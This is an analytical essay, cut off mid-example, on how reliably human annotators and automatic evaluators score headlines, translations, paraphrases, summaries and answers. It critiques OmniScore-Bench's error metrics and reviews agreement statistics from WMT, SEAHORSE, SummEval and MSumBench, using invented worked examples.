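Alam and colleagues trained 16 small models on GPT-4.1's labels, then compared the scores from these models and two Gemini models with the human averages. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the evaluator's score and the human one.

| Evaluator | Headlines | Translations | Answers | Summaries | Paraphrases |
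|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mxbai-large, the best small model | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| Range of all 16 small models | 0.60–0.74 | 0.68–0.84 | 0.64–0.80 | 1.09–1.22 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| A score of 5 for everything | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.16 |

The last row is calculated from the human means and doesn't appear in the paper. No human score can be above 5, so the error of a program that always answers 5 is exactly 5 minus the human score. Its average error over all the items would be 0.67, compared with 0.78 for mxbai-large. Although it couldn't distinguish between texts, it would have a lower error than all 18 evaluators on every task except paraphrasing, where the human scores are lower.

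The paper's other main result has the same problem. Its best evaluators came within one point of the human average on 74% of items. A program that always answered 4 would be within one point of any average from 3 to 5. The overall mean was 4.33, so at least 73% of the human averages must lie in that range, and the true share is probably much higher because most scores were 4s and 5s.

These errors therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that small trained models are substantially more reliable than the Gemini models. A Gemini model that ranked every text correctly but scored each one a point lower than people did would have an error of 1.0. The comparison does suggest that the small models learned to give generally high scores, as GPT-4.1 usually did.

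All 16 small models had higher errors than both Gemini models on summaries, but lower errors than both on the other four tasks. The small models differ in size and design but share training labels from GPT-4.1, so the labels are the likely cause. GPT-4.1's error on the informativeness of summaries was 2.6 points. If a small model copied that error and was off by about 0.6 on each of the other criteria, its average error would be roughly the 1.09 that mxbai-large got.

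Article length doesn't seem to explain the errors on summaries. According to the model's documentation, QCRI's *OmniScore mxbai*, mxbai-large reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cuts off the rest. The recommended input format puts the source before the text to be scored, so a long article could leave no room for the summary. But models in the Ettin family can read about 8,000 tokens, and their errors on summaries were no lower, at 1.10 to 1.15. Headlines also come with whole articles, and mxbai-large did best on those.

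The recommended format also begins with the task name, which Alam and colleagues say they withheld from the models. If the training inputs followed the documented format, the models could have learned to score each task differently, for example by giving summaries low informativeness scores.

The team also tested mxbai-large on PropXplain, which wasn't in the training data and contains explanations of why texts count as propaganda. The error was only 0.30, which they read as strong generalisation. But it would be odd for a model to do more than twice as well on unfamiliar material, and the error would also be low if PropXplain's scores vary little.

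A correlation with the human scores would be more informative than any of these errors, because a program that always gives the same score can't correlate with them. Alam and colleagues list Pearson's correlation among their measures but report no values for it. In its documentation, QCRI mentions low correlations on some dimensions and warns that the model's ranking of texts can be weak for certain subsets. QCRI also lists a file of the model's predictions among the published materials, so other researchers could calculate the correlations for each task and criterion.

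## Judging preserved meaning in translation and paraphrasing

Translations and paraphrases both have to keep the meaning of a short text, and annotators check both by reading the original and looking for anything the new version omits, adds or changes. Yet in OmniScore-Bench, annotators' agreement was 0.87 for translations and 0.73 for paraphrases.

A translation should convey everything in the original, and it earns no credit for using different words because the change of language requires them. A paraphrase stays in the same language, so it has to reword the original as well as preserve its meaning. An exact copy would lose nothing but would not be a paraphrase. Annotators of paraphrases therefore have to decide how much rewording the task demands and how much lost detail they will accept in return.

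### How much a paraphrase may change

Take this invented sentence:

> The council closed the harbour bridge to cars on Tuesday because engineers had found corrosion in two of its supports.

Two annotators read the OmniScore-Bench guidelines and score three paraphrases. Annotator A cares only about whether a paraphrase preserves the meaning, while Annotator B expects fresh wording and tolerates small losses of meaning.

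| Paraphrase | Informativeness (A / B) | Faithfulness (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy: "The council closed the harbour bridge to cars on Tuesday because engineers had discovered corrosion in two of its supports." | 5 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| Moderate: "On Tuesday, after engineers found two of its supports corroded, the council shut the harbour bridge to cars." | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 |
| Free: "Rusting supports have put the harbour bridge out of bounds to drivers." | 3 / 4 | 2 / 4 |

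All three read well and make sense, so both annotators give them 5s for clarity and plausibility. Their scores differ at the two extremes. B gives the near-copy a 3 for informativeness because the guidelines mention usefulness and the needs of the task, and the near-copy is useless to anyone who already has the original. A gives it a 5 because every fact is in place.

The free version leaves out the council, the engineers, the day and the number of supports, and "rusting" adds the assumption that the supports are metal. A therefore picks the anchor for a 2, in which much of the content is missing. B thinks the main point and intent are intact, which matches the anchor for a 4. A takes a point off the moderate version because "after" only implies that the corrosion caused the closure.

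A and B would still disagree if they read more carefully, because no criterion covers rewording. The instructions that Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 don't cover it either, so an exact copy of the source would deserve a 5 for both informativeness and faithfulness. Annotators who object to a copy have to lower a score meant for something else. This may have contributed to the low agreement on the informativeness of paraphrases (0.71), though it wouldn't explain why agreement on clarity was about as low (0.70). The texts may also matter. Alam and colleagues took the paraphrases from ParaSCI because its rewordings are longer and more varied in structure than usual, so more of them may resemble the free version, on which A and B disagree most.

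Other researchers treat rewording as a requirement. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022), in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, had language models paraphrase scientific papers, student theses and Wikipedia articles. From each set of candidates, they chose one that balanced high similarity in meaning with low overlap in wording. One of their examples starts from the sentence "Later in his career, Gates has pursued many business and philanthropic endeavors." Two candidates were:

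- "Later in his career, Gates focused on business and charity."
- "Gates focused on business and charitable efforts later in his career."

The two candidates scored almost the same on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings (0.84 and 0.83). The second won because it scored much lower on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in words that appear in the same order (0.35 against 0.64). Its main advantage was moving a phrase from the beginning to the end. Both candidates replace "pursued many" with "focused on", which a strict annotator could call a change of meaning.

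Wahle and colleagues accept some loss of content too. They limited paraphrases to 90% of the original's length because people tend to shorten a text when paraphrasing. One of the human-written examples they gave the models turns "This paper analyses two paraphrasing methods" into "We analyze two methods in this study", which leaves out that the methods are for paraphrasing. Under GPT-4.1's instructions for OmniScore-Bench, that omission would lower two scores.

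### What people who rated paraphrases were asked

Wahle and colleagues collected human ratings from five researchers who had published on plagiarism detection and 50 crowd workers with university degrees. Participants rated only fluency (whether a text sounded like a native speaker's), clarity (whether it was easy to follow) and coherence (whether it kept to one central idea). Kappa was 0.66 among the experts, 0.79 among the crowd workers and 0.41 between the two groups. These figures don't measure agreement on preserved meaning, since a paraphrase that reversed the original's claim could have scored 5 on all three criteria.

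Even for these qualities, the crowd workers agreed with one another more than the experts did, but the two groups agreed much less with each other. A study that had hired only crowd workers would have reported agreement of 0.79 and had no reason to suspect that experts might apply a different standard.

The texts also varied widely in quality, which tends to raise kappa. The originals averaged 3.98 for clarity, while the output of SpinnerChief, a tool that tries to replace every fourth word with a synonym, averaged 2.52.

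In a separate experiment, 50 other participants judged whether a text was original or machine-paraphrased. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, but they were right about GPT-3's paraphrases only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The kappa covers texts from all the paraphrasing tools, including some that were easier to spot. Still, such high agreement with such low accuracy on GPT-3's paraphrases suggests that participants often relied on the same misleading clues.

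### From adequacy and fluency to marked errors

Translation researchers have long asked annotators to judge adequacy, or how much of the meaning survives, and fluency, or how well the translation reads. OmniScore-Bench keeps this division under the names faithfulness and clarity, which GPT-4.1's instructions for translations equate with adequacy and fluency, respectively.

Later schemes changed both the scale and the work that annotators do before they reach a score.

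| Scheme | What the annotator does | Where the final number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy and fluency | Rates each quality on a short scale | The annotator's two ratings |
| Direct assessment | Gives the whole translation one score from 0 to 100 | The annotator's judgement |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks each error and gives it a category and a severity | A formula that adds up the errors |
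| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Marks each error as minor or major, then gives a score from 0 to 100 | The annotator's judgement, after marking the errors |

Direct assessment is quick, but a score of 70 doesn't show what was wrong with a translation. MQM records the type of each error but takes experts' time. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used a version with 13 error categories. The accuracy categories include mistranslation, omission and addition, and the fluency categories include grammar, spelling and "unnatural flow", which covers translations that are too literal. Annotators can therefore object to a word-for-word translation without lowering its accuracy score. The paraphrase annotators in OmniScore-Bench had no such category for paraphrases that nearly copied the original.

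ESA drops the detailed error categories to save time. Its scores should still be more consistent than those from direct assessment, because annotators mark the errors just before scoring.

Schemes that count errors can miss other qualities. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) were surprised that literary texts got the highest scores of any text type. They suggest that annotators may give a high mark to a translation that has no technical errors, even if it loses the author's voice. The team also hadn't selected the literary texts for difficulty, as it had the news, speech and social media texts.

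### Working out an MQM score

Suppose a German newspaper reports: "Die alte Hafenbrücke bleibt bis Ende Mai für Autos gesperrt." This means that the old harbour bridge will stay closed to cars until the end of May. A system translates it as:

> The old harbour bridge stays closed for buses until end of May.

Annotator A marks "buses" as a major mistranslation and "end of May" as a minor grammatical error, because "the" is missing. In the version of MQM used by Leiter, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models*, a major error costs 5 points and scores run from −25 to 0. If a minor error costs 1 point, a common choice, A's score is

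−(1 × 5 + 1 × 1) = −6

Annotator B marks "closed for buses" as a single major mistranslation and overlooks the missing article, which gives a score of −5. The annotators' scores are therefore close on a 25-point scale.

Their marks look much further apart. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, explain that Cohen's kappa doesn't work for marked passages, or spans, because it needs a fixed list of units to compare. Here the annotators decide for themselves where each error begins and ends and how many there are. One alternative is an F1 score that gives credit for overlapping characters. B marked all of A's "buses" but none of A's "end of May", an average of 50%. A marked 5 of the 16 characters in B's only span, or 31%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

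F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.31 / (0.50 + 0.31) ≈ 0.38

Most of this disagreement is about how much text to mark. Both annotators found the mistake that would mislead a driver.

Annotators can also mark the same spans but give different scores. If B had marked exactly the same spans as A but considered "buses" a minor error, F1 would be 1 ignoring severity, but A's score would be −6 and B's −2. Leiter and colleagues' scores cluster around multiples of five, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on which errors annotators consider major.

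When at least one annotator marks no errors in a translation, there may be no spans to compare, so Kasner and colleagues calculate agreement as 1/(1 + number of marked errors). Two annotators who both find no errors get a score of 1, while a pair in which one finds none and the other finds two gets 0.33.

### How closely translation annotators agree

A shared standard of full equivalence isn't enough to make expert translators agree closely. Yan and colleagues showed six experts 40 pairs of English translations from Chinese, one by a professional and one by GPT-4, and asked which was better. Most pairs of experts chose the same translation about 60% of the time, with a range of 50% to 82.5%. Chance would give 50%. When both translations are competent, equivalence doesn't determine which is better, so the experts have to weigh a slight inaccuracy against a slight awkwardness.

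For their main study, Yan and colleagues trained two experts per task in MQM. The experts practised on ten groups of translations and discussed their disagreements before marking the rest separately. Another two experts then reviewed and corrected the marks. For single segments, usually sentences, kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.54 across eight combinations of language and subject, averaging 0.35. Yan and colleagues compare this with kappas of 0.21 and 0.23 for existing English–German annotations from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and attribute the higher agreement to their extra round of review. Some of the improvement may come from the reviewers having seen the earlier marks, which would make the annotations more alike even if they were no more accurate.

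Annotators agreed more on the spans, where Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that not all the disagreement is about where errors begin and end.

Other MQM studies report similar difficulties. Leiter and colleagues had team members re-annotate 30 to 50 sentences for each language pair and compared how the two annotators ranked them. Kendall's tau was 0.46 for German, 0.48 for Chinese and 0.24 for Spanish. They suggest that the Spanish figure may be lower because the translations were better, or because the annotator missed errors or was more lenient. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of at most 0.51 for the overlap between rounds of human annotation on WMT's 2023 data. Annotators also disagreed about whether a segment contained any error, and on that question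 the language model Qwen3.5-397B matched the human rounds better than they matched each other.

Kocmi and colleagues report that WMT's 2025 competition covered 30 language pairs and that people evaluated about half of them. Most of these evaluations used ESA, while English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese used MQM. Annotators judged paragraphs within whole documents, and each paragraph received two annotations. Every annotator also completed one fixed set of items so that the organisers could compare how harsh and reliable they were.

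For the 12 ESA language pairs with more than one annotator, the Pearson correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic, with a median of 0.52. This measure is not affected by one annotator scoring lower than another by a constant amount.

A high correlation doesn't prove that annotators worked carefully either. The English–Ukrainian annotators had a correlation of 0.64 but spent an average of 23 seconds per segment, or 0.3 seconds per source word. Most people couldn't read a paragraph and its translation that quickly, let alone mark the errors, although seeing several translations of the same source would save some reading. The English–Japanese annotators took 89 seconds per segment and had a correlation of only 0.28. Across all the language pairs, Kocmi and colleagues found that speed didn't predict agreement.

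Much of the contrast between these results and the seemingly high 0.87 for translation in OmniScore-Bench comes from how agreement was measured. On a five-point scale, an r\*wg of 0.87 corresponds to a typical gap between annotators of about one point, a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) report that professional translators differed by an average of 13 to 20 points out of 100, depending on the setting. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, an average of 20 corresponds to a root mean square of about 25, which is also a quarter of the scale. Alam and colleagues describe their figure as strong agreement, while Zouhar and colleagues consider the differences they found to be noise and try to reduce them.

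The typical gap for OmniScore-Bench's paraphrases was larger, at 1.5 points, but its translations were probably professional, with few errors to disagree about. WMT's organisers look for harder material. For 2025 they chose difficult source texts, then kept the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

### Why rankings can be stable when scores are not

Zouhar and colleagues had professionals score translations from English into Japanese by nine systems and one human translator. They then compared the ranking of the ten based on a random part of the data with the ranking based on the full set. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged about 0.8, even though two annotators' scores for the same translation typically differed by 17 to 20 points. In a smaller test with four translators, human or machine, tau was 0.96.

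Averaging explains most of this. If the gaps between annotators behave like independent random errors, an average gap of 20 points means that each score has a typical error of about 18 points. Over 100 segments, the error in a system's average falls to

18 / √100 = 1.8 points

and the error in the difference between two systems is about 2.5 points. When annotators saw one translation at a time, the best system averaged 80.4 and the worst 58.0, a gap far too large to be noise of this kind. The top two were only 0.3 points apart, and a repeat of the study could easily reverse them.

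The study's design also removed some of the disagreement. Each annotator scored every system's translation of a given document, so a harsh annotator lowered all the systems' scores without changing their order. This wouldn't work if some systems got harsher annotators than others.

The stability check has a weakness because the random part comes from the same data as the full ranking. Zouhar and colleagues' data also allow a stricter comparison, between layouts that showed one, two, three or four translations at a time. No annotator saw the same document in more than one layout. The rankings from the one-translation and four-translation layouts put 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order. All four layouts had the same two systems at the top and the same two at the bottom. The human translation rose from fifth place when annotators saw one translation at a time to third when they saw three or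 four, while CommandA-MT fell from third to fifth.

When two systems score close together, WMT tests whether the difference could be due to chance, and it groups systems that it can't tell apart. In 2025 the human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

Even a stable ranking can be wrong if annotators share a weakness, such as overlooking omissions in fluent translations.

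### Changes at WMT in 2026

In 2025, WMT used automatic metrics to decide which systems people would evaluate. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair except one, but people rated it well below the best systems. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all systems except obviously broken ones, and to concentrate their effort through what it calls dynamic sampling (WMT, 2026). Many language pairs would have no human reference translation.

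The conference also planned to switch to contrastive evaluation, in which annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. Zouhar and colleagues developed their version for this purpose. Annotators mark errors and score each translation in steps of five points, with anchors based partly on how much work the translation still needs. A score of 85 or more means little or no proofreading, 45 to 60 means substantial revision, and 20 or less means starting again. An editor can judge how much work remains more easily than whether an error is "major", the distinction the OmniScore-Bench anchors rely on.

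Showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the average gap between annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points and the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. An error in one translation can help an annotator notice the same error in another. The gap rose to 19 points with four translations. A strong translation on the screen also lowered the scores of the others very slightly.

Paraphrase studies could use the same layout. If A and B saw the near-copy and the free version together, they would at least notice that they had to choose between closeness and fresh wording, but they would still need instructions about which to prefer.

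Noise in individual scores remains a problem when testing automatic evaluators. WMT (2026) includes a task that compares evaluators' scores with human contrastive scores, both for whole collections of text and for single segments. Averaging over many segments reduces the noise in system rankings, but a single segment has only a few human scores. If annotators' scores correlate at 0.28, as they did for English–Japanese in 2025, the average of two scores has a reliability of about 0.44. An evaluator that gave every segment its true quality score would then correlate with those averages at only √0.44 ≈ 0.66.

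## Judging summaries against a long source

Faithfulness and informativeness are harder to rate in summaries than in translations and paraphrases, because annotators compare a summary with an article many times its length instead of another short text. They must find the passage each claim is based on to judge faithfulness, and decide which parts of the article belonged in the summary to judge informativeness.

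An annotator can confirm a claim by finding one sentence that supports it, but to reject a claim they have to be sure that nothing in the article does. The Eastmere article has three sentences, so anyone can see within seconds that it doesn't mention £2 million. In *LOOMSUM*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) summarise financial reports that average about 35,000 tokens. An annotator who can't find a figure in one of those reports may have missed it.

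Disagreements about what was important come from different values, and giving annotators more time doesn't remove them. Two people who know the Eastmere article by heart can still disagree about whether the summary had to mention that cyclists can cross the bridge.

### Six questions instead of a scale

*SEAHORSE* (2023) contains 96,645 rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Eight models and human writers produced the summaries from news articles and how-to guides. The models range from one that had barely begun training to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, so the summaries contain many kinds of error.

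Raters answer six questions about a summary with yes, no or unsure. They answer the first three without seeing the article, so they can't mark down the grammar because of a false claim or use the article to make sense of a muddled sentence. The article appears for the last three. If the summary is incomprehensible, raters skip the other questions.

| Question | Article visible | Pairwise agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | "Yes" for human-written summaries | "Yes" for the weakest model |
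|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it comprehensible? | No | 0.93 | 0.49 | 97% | 71% |
| Is it free of needless repetition? | No | 0.97 | 0.87 | 97% | 43% |
| Is it grammatical? | No | 0.89 | 0.35 | 91% | 59% |
| Is all of it attributable to the article? | Yes | 0.73 | 0.47 | 54% | 27% |
| Does it capture the main ideas? | Yes | 0.68 | 0.40 | 68% | 19% |
| Is it concise? | Yes | 0.72 | 0.41 | 43% | 10% |

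The raters were full-time, paid annotators working under a project manager. In training, each one rated 20 to 30 summaries from a set of 109 with known answers. Those who did poorly got feedback and another 10 to 20 summaries, as many times as necessary. Most summaries in the collection have only one rating, but the team collected two more for a subset to measure agreement. Across all six questions, pairs of raters gave the same answer 82% of the time.

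Annotators agree slightly less about main ideas than about attribution, by both measures. This fits the idea that people differ more over what matters in an article than over whether it supports a summary. But the gap is small, and some of the disagreement could also come from raters who skim the article and misjudge its main ideas.

The attribution question covers all the information in the summary, so one unsupported first name is enough for a no. Only 54% of the human-written summaries passed, whereas the BBC summaries in OmniScore-Bench averaged 4.21 out of 5 for faithfulness. The two collections contain different texts, but OmniScore-Bench also allows minor errors in a summary rated 4. In *SEAHORSE*, the answer on attribution is yes if the summary repeats a factual error from the article. The OmniScore-Bench guidelines don't settle this case.

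Asking about attribution and main ideas separately also helps show when a system scores well on attribution by copying. PaLM, when given a single example, had the highest attribution rate of any system (71%), probably because it often copied from the article. In 14% of its summaries, the first fifth was identical to the article's opening. But only 57% of its summaries captured the main ideas, compared with 71% for a version of PaLM that the team trained further on the task.

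### Why grammar has high agreement and a low alpha

Raters gave the same answer about grammar 89% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.35, the lowest of the six. Most of the gap comes from how often they said yes. If the few "unsure" answers are ignored, the two figures together imply that about 91% of the answers were yes. Two raters who gave yes that often without reading anything would disagree on about

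2 × 0.907 × 0.093 ≈ 17%

of the summaries. The real raters disagreed on 11%, so alpha is 1 − 0.11/0.17 ≈ 0.35. For main ideas, yes and no were about equally common, and raters who ignored the summaries would have disagreed about half the time. The real raters' 32% is a larger improvement on that, which is why alpha is higher even though raw agreement is lower.

However, lopsided answers are only part of the explanation. About 87% of the answers on repetition were also yes, by the same calculation, but alpha was still 0.87. When one rater called a summary repetitive, another agreed nearly nine times out of ten. Raters mostly agreed that summaries were grammatical, but when one called a summary ungrammatical, another agreed only about two times out of five.

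Grammatical errors can be much harder to spot than a repeated phrase, as in the paper's example of a Russian word in the wrong aspect. Raters may also differ on how serious an error must be before they answer "no".

The disagreement also affects automatic evaluators, because they can't learn a standard that the raters didn't share. The team trained a model to predict the raters' answers to each question. Its predictions correlated with those answers at 0.86 for repetition, 0.45 for grammar, and between 0.50 and 0.59 for the other four questions.

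### A correlation that comes from the instructions

The instructions told raters that a summary can't be a concise representation of an article if it adds information or misses the main ideas. Raters who answered no to either question should therefore also have answered no on conciseness, and in over 99% of cases they did.

*SEAHORSE* reasonably presents the resulting correlations as evidence that raters understood the task. But they don't show whether concise summaries tend to be faithful, because the definition of conciseness guarantees much of the connection. The conciseness question adds information only about summaries that pass the other two questions.

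Disagreements about attribution also carry over to conciseness. If one rater notices an unsupported name and another overlooks it, they will disagree about attribution. They will also disagree about conciseness if the second rater finds nothing else wrong. The agreement of 0.72 on conciseness is therefore not independent of the 0.73 on attribution.

### Crowd workers and experts

Trained full-time raters are expensive, so researchers have often used crowd workers instead. *SummEval* had five crowd workers and three experts rate the same 1,600 news summaries under the same instructions. Each crowd worker had at least 10,000 approved tasks. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written a thesis on it.

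Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. In a second round, the experts rechecked scores that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. They could see one another's scores and discuss disputed cases, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of the rise must have come from corrected mistakes, but according to the paper, the procedure could also have pulled scores towards the group's average. The 0.71 therefore isn't comparable with figures from annotators who worked alone. Even after the second round, the experts disagreed most about coherence and relevance, the latter of which depends on what each expert considers important.

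The crowd workers' average scores had a correlation of close to zero with the experts', although a researcher might have preferred the crowd workers on the first-round figures alone. Random error can't explain the low correlation; the crowd workers were consistently measuring something different from what the experts measured. If alpha is treated as the reliability of a single score, the average of five crowd scores has a reliability of about 0.83, so another group of similar workers would probably have produced much the same averages.

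The paper's examples suggest what went wrong. They come from three summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover.

| Summary | Consistency (experts / crowd) | Fluency (experts / crowd) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 |
| Contains factual errors and unclear pronouns | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 |
| Accurate, but repeats words and phrases | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 |

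The crowd workers scored the repetitive summary lower for factual consistency than the one with factual errors. Their scores were also similar across criteria throughout the collection, which *SummEval* suggests could be due to a halo effect.

### Replacing the score with checks on facts

In many newer schemes, raters no longer give an overall score. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced MSumBench, which has 2,250 summaries of 150 documents in English and Chinese. The documents include news stories, medical papers, government reports and meetings. Crowd workers did two tasks, with three workers making each judgement.

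In fact verification, annotators read one sentence of a summary and decided whether the document supported it. In key-fact alignment, they started from a list of key facts, each a short statement of one essential piece of information, and decided whether a summary sentence conveyed a given fact. Faithfulness is the percentage of summary sentences without factual errors, completeness is the percentage of key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness is the percentage of summary sentences that convey a key fact.

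Annotator agreement (alpha) was 0.58 for fact verification and 0.79 for key-fact alignment. Agreement on verification ranged from 0.46 for medical papers to 0.67 for news, and agreement on alignment ranged from 0.70 for news to 0.84 for government reports.

The unit that annotators check greatly affects the scores of short summaries. The Eastmere summary is a single sentence with four claims, of which only the £2 million is unsupported. It is 75% faithful if annotators check each claim, but 0% faithful if they check whole sentences. Most XL-Sum summaries are a sentence or two long, so checking them by sentence would give very coarse scores.

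The annotators also had help from AI. For fact verification, two AI agents produced opposing arguments about whether the sentence was faithful, each citing numbered sentences in the document, and a third proposed a label based on both arguments. For key-fact alignment, the annotators saw a model's verdict and a short reason. This help means annotators have less to search for, but three people who see the same suggestion may agree because they all accept it.

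To limit this risk, Min and colleagues showed annotators arguments on both sides. They also had two bilingual specialists check the labels. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful sentences, was 92.8%, compared with 80.1% for *UniSumEval* (2024), an earlier English benchmark that also used AI assistance. The higher accuracy suggests that the annotators weren't simply accepting bad advice, but only a comparison group working without the suggestions could show how much of the agreement came from seeing them.

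### Who decides what was important

MSumBench used language models, rather than annotators, to choose the key facts. The researchers first studied human-written summaries to find the types of information that matter in each kind of document, such as decisions and proposals for meetings. GPT-4o then extracted candidate facts of those types, and three language models voted on which to keep. The alpha of 0.79 therefore measures agreement on whether a summary contains a fact, not on whether the fact matters.

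Suppose that a news editor and a cycling campaigner each list two key facts from the Eastmere article.

| Key fact | Editor's list | Campaigner's list | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will close to cars in May | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers found corrosion in its supports | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pedestrians and cyclists can still cross | No | Yes | No |
| Completeness | 100% | 50% | |

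Annotators would agree perfectly about the last column whichever list they received, but the choice of list would double or halve the summary's score.

The length of the list of key facts also matters. The best of the eight summarisers in MSumBench covered only 55% of the key facts in English. Either good summaries leave out nearly half of the essential facts, or the list includes more than a summary can reasonably hold. GPT-4.1's very low informativeness scores for XL-Sum summaries raise the same doubt.

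*UniSumEval* had three annotators review each of 2,673 candidate key facts for importance, and 2,509 (94%) were kept. But approving a fact already on a list is much easier than choosing facts from a whole document, and people may approve almost anything reasonable.

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of automatic meeting minutes, judges importance by the choices of the person who wrote the reference minutes. Annotators take a fact from the generated minutes and decide whether that writer thought it worth recording. A fact that adds detail to a point in the reference counts as important, but one on a subject the reference doesn't mention does not. This lets annotators check importance against the reference instead of deciding for themselves what matters, but it treats one writer's priorities as correct. Annotators also write a one-line reason for each label, so that the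 researchers can later see why two people disagreed.

A less arbitrary solution is the pyramid method, which Leiter and colleagues describe but consider too costly for their own study. Several people summarise the same source, and each fact's weight is the number of people who included it. If four people summarised the Eastmere article and all four mentioned the closure, three the corrosion and one the cyclists, the weights would be 4, 3 and 1. The system's summary, which leaves out the cyclists, would then score 7 out of 8, losing only one point because only one person mentioned them.

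Leiter and colleagues had their two annotators judge importance directly instead. The annotators rated how likely they would be to use each sentence of a Wikipedia section in their own summary, then matched the sentences to the summary being evaluated. On 373 summaries, Kendall's tau between the two annotators' combined relevance and factuality scores was 0.654. This is encouraging because, unlike the alpha for MSumBench, it includes any disagreement about importance. However, summaries with more facts tend to score higher under this scheme, whatever the annotators consider important. The researchers kept the summaries to similar lengths, but some of the agreement may still come from differences in the number of facts.

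### Whether faithfulness or informativeness gains more

Judging by the agreement figures, splitting the judgment into individual facts helps more with informativeness than with faithfulness. Annotators in MSumBench agreed much more closely on key-fact alignment than on fact verification, partly because they only had to compare two short statements. But much of that gain comes from sparing annotators the hardest decision, which is choosing the key facts. If two teams wrote key-fact lists independently and the lists ranked the same summaries differently, high agreement within each team would be weak evidence that the ratings were reliable.

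Splitting a summary into claims improves agreement less for faithfulness than for informativeness, but it probably improves validity more. The annotator has to look for each claim in the source, as a faithfulness rating should require anyway, and can less easily rely on a general impression of the prose. The annotator also doesn't need a list of which content matters most.

Annotators must still use some judgement, mainly about how much inference to allow. For example, if an article says that engineers found corrosion and the council then closed the bridge, a summary might say that the bridge was unsafe. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a rule for such cases in its instructions to a language model that checks summaries one sentence at a time. The summary may reword the source freely, but a sentence passes only if the source directly supports every claim in it or the inference is trivial. If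 there is doubt, the sentence fails. Guidelines for human annotators could use the same rule.

Zhou and colleagues had three annotators rate individual claims from summaries of financial reports on a five-point scale. The annotators received the relevant passages and tables, so they had little searching to do. If one annotator gave a claim a 1 and another gave it a 5, all three discussed it and settled on a score. The team also scored claims with an automatic metric that relies on an AI judge. Its correlation with the annotators' scores was 0.52 on whether the evidence supported a claim's numbers and 0.31 on whether the evidence supported an interpretation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judging interpretations is more subjective for both people and automatic evaluators, though the AI judge may simply have been worse at it.

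Splitting can also hide errors. Zhou and colleagues show that a summary can report a correct figure and a correct explanation but wrongly connect them. Suppose a summary of the Eastmere article said that engineers found the corrosion after the council had closed the bridge. The article supports both events, and only their order is wrong. An annotator who received the two facts separately would approve both. For their automatic metric, Zhou and colleagues keep such claims whole, score the figure, the explanation and the connection, and give the claim the lowest of the three scores.

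### Why clarity had the lowest agreement

Annotators agreed least on clarity among the four criteria for summaries in OmniScore-Bench, with an r\*wg of 0.68, even though they don't need the source to judge it. Leiter and colleagues similarly found that their annotators' tau was only 0.316 for readability, less than half the figure for relevance and factuality.

Judging a summary without its source can be easy. In *SEAHORSE*, raters agreed most closely on repetition, which they judged without the article. But repetition is a single visible fault, whereas readability and clarity cover many faults that annotators can weigh differently.

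The definition of clarity can't be the only reason either, since the same definition produced an r\*wg of 0.88 for headlines. Alam and colleagues don't explain the difference, so what follows is conjecture.

One possibility is that BBC summaries pack a lot of information into a sentence or two. According to the sheet, annotators should reward both conciseness and ease of reading, but a dense sentence may be concise but hard to read. Headlines are usually too short for this conflict to arise.

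Another is that annotators imagined different readers. They had all read the article before scoring, so a summary that mentions "the company" without naming it would have been clear to them. Some may have scored it on that basis, while others asked whether someone who hadn't read the article would understand it. Headlines come with articles too, but people expect a headline to leave things out.

As with the paraphrases, the cause may also be one unusually strict annotator. Agreement would then be low in only one of the four languages. If it is low in all four, researchers could test the other explanations by asking about fluency and conciseness separately, and by having some annotators rate clarity before they see the article.

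## Judging answers with and without a source text

Some question-answering systems answer from what a language model learned in training. Others use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents and the model answers from the passages it finds. What annotators do when they rate faithfulness depends on whether they have a source, as it does across the tasks in OmniScore-Bench. If they have the passages, they check whether those passages support the answer, regardless of what they know about the subject. Otherwise, they judge whether the answer is probably true.

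### One question rated both ways

Suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It isn't, but many people believe it is. A RAG system finds this invented passage:

> The Great Wall of China is far too narrow to see from the Moon with the naked eye.

Annotators A and B might give three possible answers these faithfulness scores.

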